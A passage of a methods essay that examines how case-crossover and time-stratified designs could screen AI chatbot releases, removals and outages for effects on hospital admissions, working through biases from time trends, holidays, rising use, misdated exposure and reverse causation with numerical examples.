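ChatGPT Health is an obvious candidate for a screen. In the Mount Sinai test, it showed a crisis-line banner for only four of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, Healthcare Brew reported. OpenAI said the study gave a misleading picture of how the tool performs in real use. The tool's launch date makes it very hard to settle this disagreement with hospital data.

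OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) is dated 7 January 2026, a Wednesday. Suppose the analyst counts every day from then on as exposed and uses the usual weekday-and-month strata. All strata before January contain only unexposed days, and all strata after it contain only exposed days. By the algebra above, none of them contributes, so the estimate depends entirely on January:

| Weekday | Unexposed dates in January 2026 | Exposed dates in January 2026 |
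|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 1 | 8, 15, 22, 29 |
| Friday | 2 | 9, 16, 23, 30 |
| Saturday | 3 | 10, 17, 24, 31 |
| Sunday | 4 | 11, 18, 25 |
| Monday | 5 | 12, 19, 26 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 13, 20, 27 |
| Wednesday | none | 7, 14, 21, 28 |

The Wednesdays also drop out if 7 January counts as exposed. That classification is debatable, because Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) appeared at 2 p.m. New York time. If the analyst counted 7 January as unexposed, the Wednesdays would stay in the analysis, with that day as their only unexposed one.

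Each of the other six strata has only one unexposed day, and all six days fall between 1 and 6 January. Suppose the holiday makes admissions for some illness 20 percent lower on those days than later in the month. A tool with no effect on admissions would then appear to have a rate ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Adding more hospitals would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. The analyst could estimate the usual New Year dip from earlier years, but would then have to assume that the 2026 dip was the same size.

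Longer strata don't solve the problem. A block from 10 December to 3 February has four of each weekday before the launch and four from the launch onwards, so every day contributes. But the unexposed days include Christmas, and the study simply compares the period before the launch with the period after it. If an illness rose by 3 percent a week for unrelated reasons, the rate ratio for a harmless tool would be about 1.13.

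Even a perfect January comparison that found no rise in admissions would not show that ChatGPT Health was safe, because hardly anyone had it. OpenAI opened a waiting list on 7 January and admitted a small group of early users, none in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It planned to include all users on the web and iOS "in the coming weeks". On 25 February, Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, still described a small group of early users. OpenAI did not begin a general release to US adults until 23 July. In mid-November the tool was still restricted to US users on the web, iPhone and iPad, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

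The July date falls at a better point in the month. It leaves nine exposed days at the end, and every weekday has at least three unexposed dates before them. But the release only began on 23 July, and OpenAI had started giving paying users a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July. Comparing late July with early July therefore also compares two models.

### Changes that come and go

Temporary changes suit the design best because they can have unexposed days before and after them. The toxic algal blooms that Rizzo and colleagues studied also come and go.

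The withdrawn version of o4-mini shows the advantage of having control days both before and after the exposure. Suppose it was in service from Monday 2 June to Friday 6 June 2025. Monthly strata would take every control day from later in June, whereas a five-week block starting on 19 May would supply two control days before each exposed day and two after. With the same 3 percent weekly rise in illness that produced a ratio of 1.13 for the lasting change, the five-week block would give a ratio of 0.999. A steady trend would therefore cause almost no bias, though an outbreak confined to the exposed week would still bias the result.

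o4-mini was probably a poor candidate in other ways, since it was not the model most people used. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 affected ChatGPT's default model and is a better one. Some apparently temporary changes are also messier than they look. When OpenAI shortened thinking times on 10 January 2026, it did so deliberately for the "Light" and "Standard" settings and by accident for "Extended". It restored only "Extended" in February, so the same event was temporary for some users and lasting for others, and no hospital record would show which patient was which.

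A lasting change can still fit the design if its effect is brief, as Bots and colleagues explain using vaccination as an example. GPT-4o was removed on Friday 13 February 2026, and an analyst might suspect that losing a familiar companion causes distress for about a week. The exposure would then be the week of 13 to 19 February, not all the time after the removal. February 2026 had four of each weekday, so every stratum would contain one exposed day and three unexposed ones.

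In this version of the study, the analyst has to specify the length of the effect in advance. If the distress lasted longer than that, some of the control days would also have raised rates and the estimate would be too low. OpenAI announced the removal on 29 January, so some people may have been distressed before it happened. The exposed week also included Valentine's Day and a US public holiday. This version also can't detect a slow harm from the replacement model, which may be what people care about most.

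### What an outage can test

Outages suit the design in some ways. They begin and end abruptly, they can recur, and a technical fault has no obvious connection with the health of the people who use the system. An analyst could combine many outages from several years, each with its own control days.

However, an outage shows the effect of losing the system, not whether a new version is worse than the old one. An update can increase admissions even if the chatbot still prevents some overall. Suppose a region has 100 emergency admissions a day when no chatbot is available, 90 with the old version and 95 with the new one. Comparing the new version with the old gives a rate ratio of 95/90, or 1.06, so the update did harm. Comparing an outage with normal service under the new version gives 100/95, or 1.05, so admissions rise during the outage. An analyst who looked only at outages would correctly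 conclude that the chatbot prevents admissions, but would miss the harm from the update.

During an outage, some people will open a rival chatbot, some will phone a doctor and others will wait until the service returns. The estimate therefore compares the chatbot with this mix of alternatives, which may change from year to year. Hospital AI poses a further problem, because a fault that stops the triage algorithm may also stop staff from recording admissions. Recorded admissions would then fall even if just as many patients arrived.

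### Which versions the estimate compares

A variable that equals 1 on some days and 0 on others can combine many different systems. Parikh and colleagues apply the epidemiological term "multiple versions of treatment" to chatbots. A chatbot adapts to its user, so daily use of the same one is a different exposure for each person. Companies also vary which model a user gets. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI gave most paying users a model called Sol and free users one called Luna. In July 2026, people who reached their usage limit on the standard model received a smaller one instead, so one person could use two models on the same day.

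The model version that responds may depend on the user's state of mind. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. It also began sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to that model when the user had chosen another non-reasoning model. A screen for psychiatric admissions that recorded only the selected model could therefore assign the wrong version to the people most likely to be admitted.

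Control days have the same problem. Between 3 and 18 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant twice, introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking and a smaller version of it, and removed the GPT-5.1 models, moving their existing conversations to newer models. An analyst trying to isolate one of these changes would find few days that month on which everything else was the same.

Using a separate term for each update prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. If one update raised admissions by 10 percent and another lowered them by 10 percent, a single exposure covering both, such as "the first three days after any release", would have a rate ratio close to 1. However, separate terms reduce statistical power because each is estimated from fewer days.

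Shared exposure does have the advantage that the population's rate ratio includes harm to people who don't use the AI themselves. Parikh and colleagues point out that one person's use of AI can affect other people, which complicates studies that classify individuals as users or non-users. For example, a parent may follow a chatbot's advice about a sick child who has never used it. A count of everyone's admissions would include any admission of that child, so the analyst doesn't have to trace the indirect harm.

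The analyst should write out the full comparison before looking at the health data. For the July release of ChatGPT Health, it would be roughly the number of emergency admissions among US adults from 23 to 31 July divided by the number on the same weekdays from 1 to 22 July. Very few adults had access to the tool in the earlier period, and a growing number had access in the later one. Paying users also began to change models partway through the earlier period. A ratio above 1 could come from the health tool, from GPT-5.6 Sol or from something else that happened in late July.

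## Time trends that imitate or hide a harm

Hospital admissions rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the use of AI products also rises and falls. An exposure trend is a rise or fall over calendar time in how common the exposure is. An outcome trend is a rise or fall in how often an illness occurs, or in how often hospitals record it, for reasons other than the exposure.

If all the control periods come before the event, an exposure trend alone is enough to bias the estimate, as with the harmless app whose use grew from 10 to 14 percent during a month. In a time-stratified study, trends bias the estimate only if exposure and underlying risk both change within the stratum.

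### The arithmetic of a trend

Take an exposure that everyone shares and that is either on or off. Let *g*(*t*) be the underlying risk on day *t*, meaning the risk there would have been without the AI change. If the change has no effect, events simply follow *g*(*t*), and the estimate from one stratum is:

apparent rate ratio = average *g* on exposed days / average *g* on unexposed days

When *g* is constant within the stratum, this factor equals 1 however the exposure varies. If the change has a real effect R, the trend multiplies R by the same factor. Lumley and Levy likewise require the underlying risk to be roughly unrelated to the exposure among the days compared.

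If emergency visits grow by 1 percent a week for unrelated reasons, the four Fridays of a month might have 100, 101, 102 and 103 visits. A harmless change in force only on the last Friday would have an apparent rate ratio of 103/101, or about 1.02, where 101 is the average of the other three Fridays. If visits fell by 1 percent a week instead, the ratio would be 97/99, or about 0.98, and the trend would hide a real increase of 2 percent.

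For a slow, steady trend, the error is approximately the weekly growth multiplied by the gap, in weeks, between the average exposed date and the average unexposed date. If only the last of four Fridays is exposed, it falls in week 4 and the other three average week 2, so the gap is two weeks and weekly growth of 1 percent produces an error of 2 percent. For a lasting change, the gap in weeks in the month of release is always half the number of days in the stratum. With four Fridays, it is two weeks whether the change takes effect on the second, third or fourth, so launching mid-month does not reduce the error from a steady trend.

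If the exposed day is the middle one of five, the gap is zero and a linear trend cancels exactly. But the middle is a bad place to be if the illness peaks there. The table shows the apparent rate ratio of a harmless change under a steady rise and under a small epidemic:

| Fridays on which the change was in force | Steady rise: 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 visits | Epidemic: 100, 130, 160, 130, 100 visits |
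|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Third only | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Fifth only | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Third to fifth | 1.02 | 1.13 |

A 2 percent error from a time trend hardly matters in a study of 1,000 events. If one Friday in four is exposed, the standard error of the log rate ratio is about 0.07. With 100,000 events it falls to about 0.007, so the same error is nearly three standard errors, and a harmless update would produce a statistically significant result. More data make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the error from the trend, so a national screen needs tighter control of trends than a study in one hospital does.

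Errors from a time trend tend to average out when an exposure recurs many times during a study, as pollution does. If a change were in force only on the first of four Fridays, the estimate of its effect would be 2 percent too low, which would offset the error from a change in force only on the last. A single AI update happens only once, so its error isn't averaged out, and including more patients doesn't reduce it.

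Trends can also bias estimates by far more than 2 percent. *Control for seasonal variation and time trend in case-crossover studies* (Bateson and Schwartz, 1999) simulated data with true relative risks of 1.10 and 2.00, then added seasonal patterns and long-term trends. Some estimates reached 3.18. Using control days one week before and one week after the event brought the estimates back to 1.10 and 2.01, but this worked less well when the control days were further from the event. The four other schemes tested failed to control the trends, though the time-stratified scheme was not among them. The successful scheme was 66 percent as efficient as a Poisson regression, which makes its confidence intervals about 23 percent wider.

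### What the usual strata remove and what they leave

Strata made of the same weekday in the same month control for seasonal patterns, weekly patterns in hospital activity and most slow growth. Rizzo and colleagues add that matching on the year removes long-term changes in how people use emergency departments. This adjustment is more flexible than fitting a single smooth curve through the data. Perreault and colleagues point out that it amounts to fitting a separate time trend for each day of the week, so it allows for Mondays getting busier over the years while Sundays stay the same.

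Population size usually needs no adjustment either. Kassem and colleagues did not adjust for the number of children in each postal area of Ontario because that number barely changes from one week to the next. They note that factors that change over short periods, such as humidity, could still bias the results. A screen of AI changes has more of these factors to account for.

Public holidays are the most predictable time pattern that can imitate or hide a harm. *Apparent Temperature and Cause-Specific Emergency Hospital Admissions in Greater Copenhagen, Denmark* used weekday-and-month strata and still needed separate terms for holidays. The week after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, 13 to 19 February 2026, included Presidents' Day in the United States, on Monday the 16th. If admissions for some illness were 30 percent lower on that Monday and normal on the other six days, a harmless removal would have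 a rate ratio of about 0.96. A removal that raised admissions by 4 percent would have a rate ratio of about 1, so the holiday would hide the increase.

A holiday term can correct this only if the data include other holidays. In an analysis of February 2026 alone, the term would absorb whatever happened on Presidents' Day, so that day would contribute nothing to the estimate. Several years of data would help, although the effect of Christmas is a poor predictor of the effect of Presidents' Day. *Short-Term Effects of Air Pollution on Cardiovascular Hospitalizations*, a study of the Italian city of Pisa, marked the days around Christmas and Easter as well as the holidays themselves. Easter also moves between March and April, and in 2025 it fell just before the GPT-4o update.

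The Pisa study also included a variable for influenza, set to 1 in the periods of highest incidence and to 0 otherwise. This separates winter peaks from the rest of the year, but it can't capture a wave that doubles within the peak period. Weekly case counts would capture it better. A third variable marked the period from mid-July to the end of August, when many residents leave the city. If an American city emptied in the same way, an analyst who compared the days after ChatGPT Health's release on 23 July with the days before it would find fewer admissions because fewer people were there. The tool would then look safer than it was.

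Heat is easier to adjust for because weather stations measure it every day. If an analyst left it out, a harmless update that was in service only during an Ontario heat wave would have a rate ratio of about 1.29 for children's asthma admissions, based on figures from Kassem and colleagues. School terms matter most for teenagers, whose psychiatric visits often drop when the holidays begin. A release in the last week of June or the first week of September is therefore a poor candidate for screening in that age group.

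News coverage is harder to measure than the weather and more closely tied to AI changes, because the press reports on updates that go wrong. Relatives who read about chatbots and delusions may bring someone to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and psychiatrists may choose a different diagnosis. Suppose hospitals normally record 20 cases of delusional disorder a day, and publicity leads doctors to give that diagnosis to five more patients a day who would otherwise have been recorded as having unspecified psychosis. The rate ratio for delusional disorder would be 1.25 even though no more people had fallen ill. Adding the two diagnoses together would reveal the switch, because the total would be unchanged.

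This bias imitates a harm if the coverage peaks while the update is in service. If the coverage comes mainly after the company has withdrawn the update, it raises the counts on the later control days and can hide a harm.

Two products may change in the same week, because rival companies sometimes time their releases to compete and one company may release several things together. Bots and colleagues note that an analyst can adjust for a confounder that changes over time only if its timing doesn't completely overlap with that of the exposure. If two updates began and ended on the same days, no statistical adjustment could separate their effects.

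### When use of a product is growing

A study of personal use has to take its control periods from before the event, so it has no protection against bias from a trend in exposure, even if the underlying risk is constant.

The size of the bias depends on people's habits as well as on the growth. If 20 percent of people use a harmless chatbot in one week and 20.2 percent in the next, its use has grown by 1 percent. If each person's use in one week were unrelated to their use in the other, the odds ratio would be about 1.01. But most users are regulars. If 19.5 percent used it in both weeks, then 0.7 percent used it only in the later week and 0.5 percent only in the earlier one, and the odds ratio would be 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. People who used it in both weeks contribute nothing to the estimate, so the growth is large relative to the few who used it in only one.

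A test on newly marketed medicines shows how serious this problem can be. Researchers used records from 2000 to 2006 from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to simulate monitoring three drugs from the day each went on sale. They looked for heart attacks after valdecoxib, a painkiller, and aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, and for acute liver failure after telithromycin, an antibiotic. They repeated the case-crossover analysis for each drug as new records accumulated.

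In the first months after valdecoxib reached the market, the analysis suggested that the drug multiplied the risk of a heart attack by 12. The researchers considered this implausible. They ran the same comparison, using the same dates, on people of the same age and sex who had not had a heart attack, and found an odds ratio of 4.5. Valdecoxib can't have caused heart attacks in people who had none, so this figure measured the rise in prescribing. As monitoring went on and uptake slowed, the estimate among the heart attack patients dropped quickly to 1.4. The estimates for the other two drugs followed a similar pattern.

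Dividing 12 by 4.5 gives about 2.7, so most of the early excess disappears once the analysis adjusts for rising use. The researchers found that this correction made the estimates for valdecoxib more consistent across monitoring periods, but that doesn't prove the corrected estimates were right. Valdecoxib's manufacturer withdrew it in 2005, partly because of concern about its effects on the heart, so some of the remaining excess may have been real.

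Rofecoxib, a related painkiller, is harder to interpret because it did harm people's hearts. In British records, a case-crossover analysis would have detected the harm after the drug had been on the market for two years, a year earlier than a comparison between different patients. Its first significant estimate was a relative risk of 3.94, but its estimate over the whole study was 1.83, compared with 1.18 from the comparison between patients. Rising use of the drug may have contributed to the early signal. But estimates that have only just become significant also tend to be too high by chance, so the later fall is not clear evidence of a trend bias.

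The systematic review *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* found three case-crossover studies that reported an exposure trend but did not adjust for it.

AI products resemble new drugs in this respect. ChatGPT as a whole grew by roughly 1 percent a week between April 2025 and July 2026, and the example above shows that even this modest growth can matter when use is habitual. New features grow much faster. An American admitted to hospital in the first week of August 2026 could easily have used ChatGPT Health that week, but only a small group of early users had access in the first week of July. If an analyst compared those two weeks, nearly everyone who had used the tool in only one of them would have used it in August, so the odds ratio would be very large even if the tool were harmless.

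The bias will be greatest just after launch, when a screen would be most useful. Analysts can at least spot the problem by plotting weekly use, as Bots and colleagues suggest for prescriptions.

### Measuring the trend in people without the event

The comparison with people who had not had a heart attack is an example of the case-time-control design, which the epidemiologist Samy Suissa proposed in 1995. The analyst matches each case to someone without the event, gives that person the case's event date, and compares their exposure in the same two periods. The analyst then divides the cases' odds ratio by the matched people's odds ratio, which measures the exposure trend.

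In the two-period algebra, the cases' odds ratio was R × *a*/*b*, where *a*/*b* reflected the exposure trend. Data from people without the event give an estimate of *a*/*b* alone, so dividing the cases' odds ratio by that estimate leaves R.

Suppose that the analyst finds 1,000 matched people without the event to set beside the 1,000 invented cases in the first four-cell table:

| | Exposed in later period only | Exposed in earlier period only | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
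|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the event | 60 | 30 | 2.00 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| People without the event | 45 | 30 | 1.50 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| Corrected estimate | | | 1.33 | 0.7 to 2.5 |

The signal, which was clear before, is now uncertain. The estimate is lower, and its interval is wider because the estimate now depends on chance variation in four counts instead of two. More controls per case would narrow the interval somewhat.

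This correction is useless for an exposure that everyone shares. If the analyst assigns exposure by calendar date, a control with the same date as a case has the same exposure in both periods. The two odds ratios are then identical and the corrected estimate is always 1, even if the update doubled admissions. The design can help only with personal exposure, which requires usage records for healthy people as well as patients.

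It also assumes that the exposure trend is the same in people with and without the event, apart from any effect of the exposure. Bots and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail in drug studies because cases are often sicker and take more medicine as the event approaches. The same could happen with chatbots if people who are becoming unwell talk to them more.

Sander Greenland, another epidemiologist, criticized the design in 1996 with counterexamples in which it failed. The main problem is that the correction brings back the comparison between different people that a case-crossover study avoids. If use was flat among the elderly patients in a study but grew by half among younger controls, a harmless product would have an odds ratio of 1 before the correction and 1/1.5, or 0.67, after it. Suissa replied that the design rests on an explicit model and is valid only under that model's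 conditions. The analyst must therefore judge whether the conditions hold, often with little evidence.

Shahn and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call time-modified confounding. A fixed trait can still bias a case-crossover study if it predicts both a person's risk and the change in their exposure. For example, a population might have two groups of equal size, one with nine times the other's risk of being admitted. In the high-risk group, 6 percent of people used a harmless chatbot only in the later period and 4 percent only in the earlier one. In the low-risk group, the figures are reversed. Across the whole population, both figures are 5 percent, so there is no overall trend. But nine out of ten cases come from the high-risk group, so 5.8 percent of cases used the chatbot only in the later period and 4.2 percent only in the earlier one, which gives an odds ratio of 1.38.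 Dividing by the trend among controls drawn from the general population would not remove this bias, because that trend is 1.0.

Matching the controls to the cases on age, sex and disease risk score should make the two trends more alike. Another solution is to choose controls who will soon become cases.

### Using future cases

In the case-case-time-control design, the controls are people who have the same event later. Someone admitted in September can serve as a control for someone admitted in May, if the analyst looks only at what the September patient was doing up to May. Future cases probably resemble current cases more closely than people who never fall ill do. In the example with two risk groups, future cases would show the same ratio of 1.38 as current cases, and the corrected estimate would be 1.

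Leung, Turner and colleagues (2024) used this method in Victoria, Australia, in *Gabapentinoids and Risk of Hip Fracture*. Gabapentinoids are drugs for nerve pain and epilepsy that can cause dizziness and poor balance. Prescriptions in Australia rose eightfold between 2012 and 2018, and about a third of patients took the drugs persistently, so an ordinary case-crossover study would probably have exaggerated the risk.

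Leung and colleagues compared the 60 days before each patient's hip fracture with an earlier 60-day period. They left 60 days between the two periods because patients might still have had tablets left over. They matched each of 2,644 patients with up to five others of the same sex and similar age who broke a hip 60 to 365 days later.

| | Drug dispensed in later period only | Drug dispensed in earlier period only | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
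|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current cases | 402 | 205 | 1.96 | 1.66 to 2.32 |
| Future cases | 1,343 | 915 | 1.47 | 1.35 to 1.60 |
| Corrected estimate | | | 1.34 | 1.11 to 1.61 |

Accounting for the trend lowered the apparent increase in the odds of a fracture from 96 percent to 34 percent. Also adjusting for opioids and other drugs that make falls more likely lowered it slightly further, to 30 percent. A harm remained, but ignoring the trend would have made it look about three times as large.

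The results for patients with kidney disease show how much the equal-trends assumption matters. The trend ratio was 1.58 among future cases without kidney disease but 0.96 among those with it, so use was not rising in that group. Current cases with kidney disease had an uncorrected odds ratio of 2.47, which becomes 2.56 when divided by their own group's trend. If Leung and colleagues had used the trend from patients without kidney disease, they would have gotten about 1.6 and missed much of the association in the group where it was strongest.

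Small numbers make the correction fragile. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Association between venlafaxine use and the risk of withdrawal from nonopioid substances*, asked whether venlafaxine, an antidepressant, made a withdrawal diagnosis less likely among people in Taiwan with a record of using drugs such as methamphetamine. Among 3,588 current cases, 18 had taken venlafaxine only in the later period and 20 only in the earlier one, which gives an odds ratio of 0.90. Among the same number of future cases, the counts were 23 and 9, which gives an odds ratio of 2.56. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second gives 0.35, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.96.

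Nearly all of the apparent protection therefore comes from the controls, particularly because only nine of them had taken the drug in the earlier period alone. The estimate was 0.60 with controls who never had a withdrawal diagnosis during the study, and 0.69 with future cases who had their event 120 to 365 days later instead of 60 to 180. Both intervals included 1. Wei and colleagues see strong grounds for doctors to consider venlafaxine, which seems too confident for a result that depends so heavily on the choice of controls.

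Future cases would be practical to use in a study of chatbots and psychiatric admissions. A hospital that collected chat logs from its own patients, as UCSF and Stanford plan to do, could use the earlier logs of people admitted later in the year and wouldn't need logs from the general public.

Choosing the interval would be difficult, though. Suppose that mania makes people use a chatbot more during the last week before admission. Patients who are still two months away from admission won't show that increase, so dividing by their trend won't remove it, and a symptom will still look like a cause. Suppose instead that heavy use really does make people ill, but over several months. Many future cases will then already be increasing their use, and the correction will hide part of the harm the study was meant to find.

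## Errors in the timing of exposure

All the estimates so far have relied on correct dates for the exposure and the illness. The analyst also has to decide how long after an exposure a harm could appear. Suppose that a harmful update is in service on the second of four Fridays and raises admissions that day from 100 to 120. The table shows how timing errors change the estimate:

| Timing error | Admissions on the four Fridays | Apparent rate ratio |
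|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 120, 100, 100 | 1.20 |
| Only half the population has the update on the second Friday | 100, 110, 100, 100 | 1.10 |
| The analyst marks the third Friday as exposed instead of the second | 100, 120, 100, 100 | 0.94 |
| Half of the excess lasts until the following Friday | 100, 120, 110, 100 | 1.16 |
| The harm appears two weeks later | 100, 100, 100, 120 | 0.94 |

Every error lowers the estimate, and two of them make a harmful update look protective. None of the errors can make a harmless update look harmful if the underlying risk is steady, because there are no excess events to assign to the wrong day. Timing errors are more dangerous in studies of personal exposure, where some can produce a false signal.

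### Misdated releases

If the update has a rate ratio of 1.20 and half the population has it on the exposed day, admissions that day are 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.10 times the usual number. More generally, if a share *f* of the population has a change with rate ratio R, the apparent ratio is 1 + *f* × (R − 1). Early access on the control days lowers the apparent ratio further. If a quarter of the population already had the update on those days, the ratio would be 1.10/1.05, or about 1.05.

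The simplest remedy is to exclude the days when the rollout was incomplete, but this may leave few exposed days if the change lasted only a few days. Alternatively, the analyst can code exposure on those days as the share of people who had the change, such as 0.5, instead of 0 or 1. If the true ratio is 1.20, the modeled ratio on a half-exposed day is √1.20, or 1.095, which is close to the correct 1.10. Release notes usually give dates but not shares, so the analyst would need to get the shares from the company.

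### Delay, carryover and slow harm

Bad advice about insulin might put someone in hospital two days later. If an update was in service from Monday to Wednesday and all its harm came two days after exposure, the excess admissions would fall on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. An analyst who counted only Monday to Wednesday as exposed would include only one of those three days, and a true ratio of 1.20 would appear as about 1.07. Counting the whole week as exposed would include all three, but also four days with no excess, and the ratio would appear as about 1.09.

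Takeuchi, Shinozaki and Matsuyama (2018), in *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series*, simulated patients whose risk changed for 15 days after each exposure. Setting the risk period too short or too long biased the case-crossover estimates. The length of the period can also matter in real data. Kubota and Kelly cite a study of bleeding and warfarin, a blood thinner, that found a rate ratio of 0.98 with a one-month exposure period and 3.57 with a one-year period. Correcting for the exposure trend reduced the one-year figure to 1.72.

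A screen of many illnesses makes the choice harder because no single delay suits them all. *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications* screened every prescribed drug in Sweden and Norway with the same case, control and gap periods, and listed this among its limitations. Pollution researchers can estimate the delay instead of choosing it. *Association between short-term exposure to air pollution and ischemic stroke onset* combined the time-stratified design with a distributed lag model, which estimates the effect at different delays after the exposure. This works well for pollution because levels rise and fall many times. A single AI update gives only one run of exposed days, so the estimate for each delay would depend on very few days.

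Carryover makes control days look too much like exposed days, which biases the estimate towards 1. According to Bots and colleagues, the usual remedy is to leave a gap between the case and control periods. Weekday strata already contain one, because the nearest control day is a week away. If an update ran from Monday to Wednesday, its effect would have to last until the following Monday to reach any control day.

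The design can hardly detect harm that builds up over months. Suppose each week of chatbot use raises a person's risk of an illness by another 1 percent of its normal level, so the risk is about 50 percent higher after a year. If everyone starts on the third of a month's four Fridays, the risk is still normal that day and 1 percent higher on the fourth. The apparent rate ratio for the month is 1.005. Later months don't affect the estimate because every day in them is exposed. A null result would therefore be almost no evidence against this kind of harm.

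### When the diagnosis comes late

Hospital records usually give the date a patient arrived, not the date the illness began. Johnson, Villeneuve and colleagues (2011), in *A retrospective cohort study of stroke onset*, asked stroke patients at two hospitals in Edmonton, Canada, when their symptoms had started. Of the 241 who could say, 27 percent had noticed symptoms at least a day before they came in. The median delay among these patients was one day and the longest was 12.

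To estimate the resulting error, Johnson and colleagues used this formula:

share of the effect that remains = V / (V + D)

V is the variance of pollution on the day of onset, and D is the variance of the difference in pollution between that day and the day of arrival. They calculated that late arrival would lead a study to understate the effect of nitrogen dioxide by 16 percent and the effect of fine particles by 20 percent. An odds ratio of 1.26 from their earlier work would have been 1.32 with the correct dates. They took these variances from the patients who came late, so the error across all patients may be smaller. Johnson and colleagues report that *Air Pollution and Risk of Stroke* (Lokken, Wellenius and colleagues, 2009) found that the error could reach 40 percent in Boston, where 53 percent of patients had a delay of at least a day.

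With the Edmonton delays, a one-day update with a true ratio of 1.20 would have an apparent ratio of about 1.15, because 27 percent of the patients arriving that day would have fallen ill before the update. If the update lasted five days and all late patients arrived one day late, only the first day would be diluted, and the apparent ratio would be about 1.19. Heart attack patients typically take only 2.3 to 4.7 hours to reach hospital, according to *Triggering of Transmural Infarctions, but Not Nontransmural Infarctions, by Ambient Fine Particles*. This delay matters little for a week-long update, but it could hide most of the effect of a three-hour outage.

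Statistical corrections exist, but *Corrections for measurement error due to delayed onset of illness* found that all the methods it considered need separate data on how long the delays are. A hospital could collect this data for stroke by questioning a sample of patients, as the Edmonton researchers did. Collecting it for delusions would be much harder, and Bots and colleagues advise against self-controlled designs for diseases with an unclear onset.

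An AI change could also alter the delay between symptoms and admission. Suppose a new model is better at telling people with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance, and each day 10 people who would have come in the next day come in that day instead. Admissions rise from 100 to 110 on the first day. They then return to 100, because each day 10 patients come in early and 10 who would have come in that day have already done so. If the model was in service for only one day, the faster admissions would look like a 10 percent increase in strokes.

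### When symptoms lead to chatbot use

In a study of personal exposure, the illness may come before the exposure and lead to it. Drug researchers call this reverse causation, or protopathic bias. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* gives the example of painkillers, which are strongly associated with advanced prostate cancer because patients take them for pain from undiagnosed cancer that has spread to their bones.

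People with worrying symptoms may ask a chatbot about them. Suppose that among 1,000 heart attack patients, 20 asked a chatbot a health question only on the control day and 100 asked one only on the day of the attack. Suppose also that 80 of those 100 asked because their chest already hurt, and that the chatbot harmed nobody. The odds ratio would still be 100/20, or 5.

A common remedy is to ignore any use within a set gap before the event. This works if the early symptoms began inside the gap and any harm from the chatbot takes longer than the gap to appear. In the heart attack example, a one-day gap would remove the 80 misleading conversations. But if the chatbot caused harm by telling people with chest pain to stay at home, the gap would also remove the conversations that show it.

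A short gap also fails when an illness develops slowly. If someone sleeps badly and talks to a chatbot all night for two months before a psychotic episode, excluding the week before the episode makes little difference. *Reverse causation bias* describes a skin lymphoma that doctors can mistake for eczema for years, so an eczema ointment may appear to cause the lymphoma. For painkillers and prostate cancer, the suggested remedy is to exclude the first year of use.

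Plotting when people first used the product before the event can help the analyst choose a gap. *Proton Pump Inhibitor Use and Clinical Outcomes in Atrial Fibrillation During Anticoagulation*, a study of stomach-acid drugs, did this to check a gap of seven days. It treated any cluster of first prescriptions just before the event as a possible timing bias, not as evidence of an effect. A cluster of chatbot use before a psychiatric admission would also be ambiguous, because it would appear whether the use triggered the illness or was a symptom of it. Reading the conversations might help, for example by showing whether the user expressed a delusion before the chatbot encouraged it.

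As another check, Bots and colleagues suggest comparing the exposure with a similar one that is subject to the same bias. For chatbot questions, the comparison might be web searches about health. If the odds ratio before a heart attack is 5 for chatbot questions and 4 for searches, dividing 5 by 4 gives an adjusted odds ratio of 1.25. This assumes that symptoms increase the use of both equally and that the searches themselves do no harm.

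Sometimes an exposure is recorded only because the event occurred. *Risks of myocarditis, pericarditis, and cardiac arrhythmias associated with COVID-19 vaccination* had this problem because hospitals tested patients for COVID-19 when they arrived with heart trouble, so many infections first appeared in the records on the day of admission. The study therefore analysed that day separately. The same problem would arise if psychiatric staff asked new patients about chatbots and the analyst treated the date of the note as the date of use.

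### When use continues for months

The bias that Kubota and Kelly found in long-running use arises even when all the dates are right, as a small example shows. Suppose each person's history has three periods, the last of which is the case period, and everyone who uses a product does so for several periods in a row. Suppose also that the true rate ratio is 4.

| First control period | Second control period | Case period | Number of cases |
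|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed | 400 |
| Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed | 400 |
| Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed | 100 |
| Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | 100 |

Among people with one exposed period, 400 were exposed at the event and 100 were not, so the odds are R to 1. Standard conditional logistic regression models the odds as R to 2, because it assumes that the exposed period was equally likely to be any of the three. But it was never the middle one, since nobody used the product for only one period. Among people with two exposed periods, the odds are again R to 1, but the regression models them as 2R to 1. The two errors cancel when R is 1, but when R is 4 the regression gives an estimate of 4.6.

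The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this problem by comparing the case period with each control period separately. Only the case period was exposed in 400 × 2 + 400 × 1 = 1,200 pairs, and only the control period was exposed in 100 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 300 pairs. The ratio of these counts is 4, which is the correct value.

The error grows with the number of control periods. In a simulation by Kubota and Kelly, 60 patients a day started a drug and took it for 60, 120 or 180 days. Its effect disappeared within a day of the last dose. Kubota and Kelly compared the day of the event with one to 60 earlier days. In some versions, 30 percent of patients switched to another drug when their treatment ended, and the study stopped following them.

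| True rate ratio | Patients who switched | One control day | 60 control days, standard regression | 60 control days, Mantel-Haenszel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | None | 4.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
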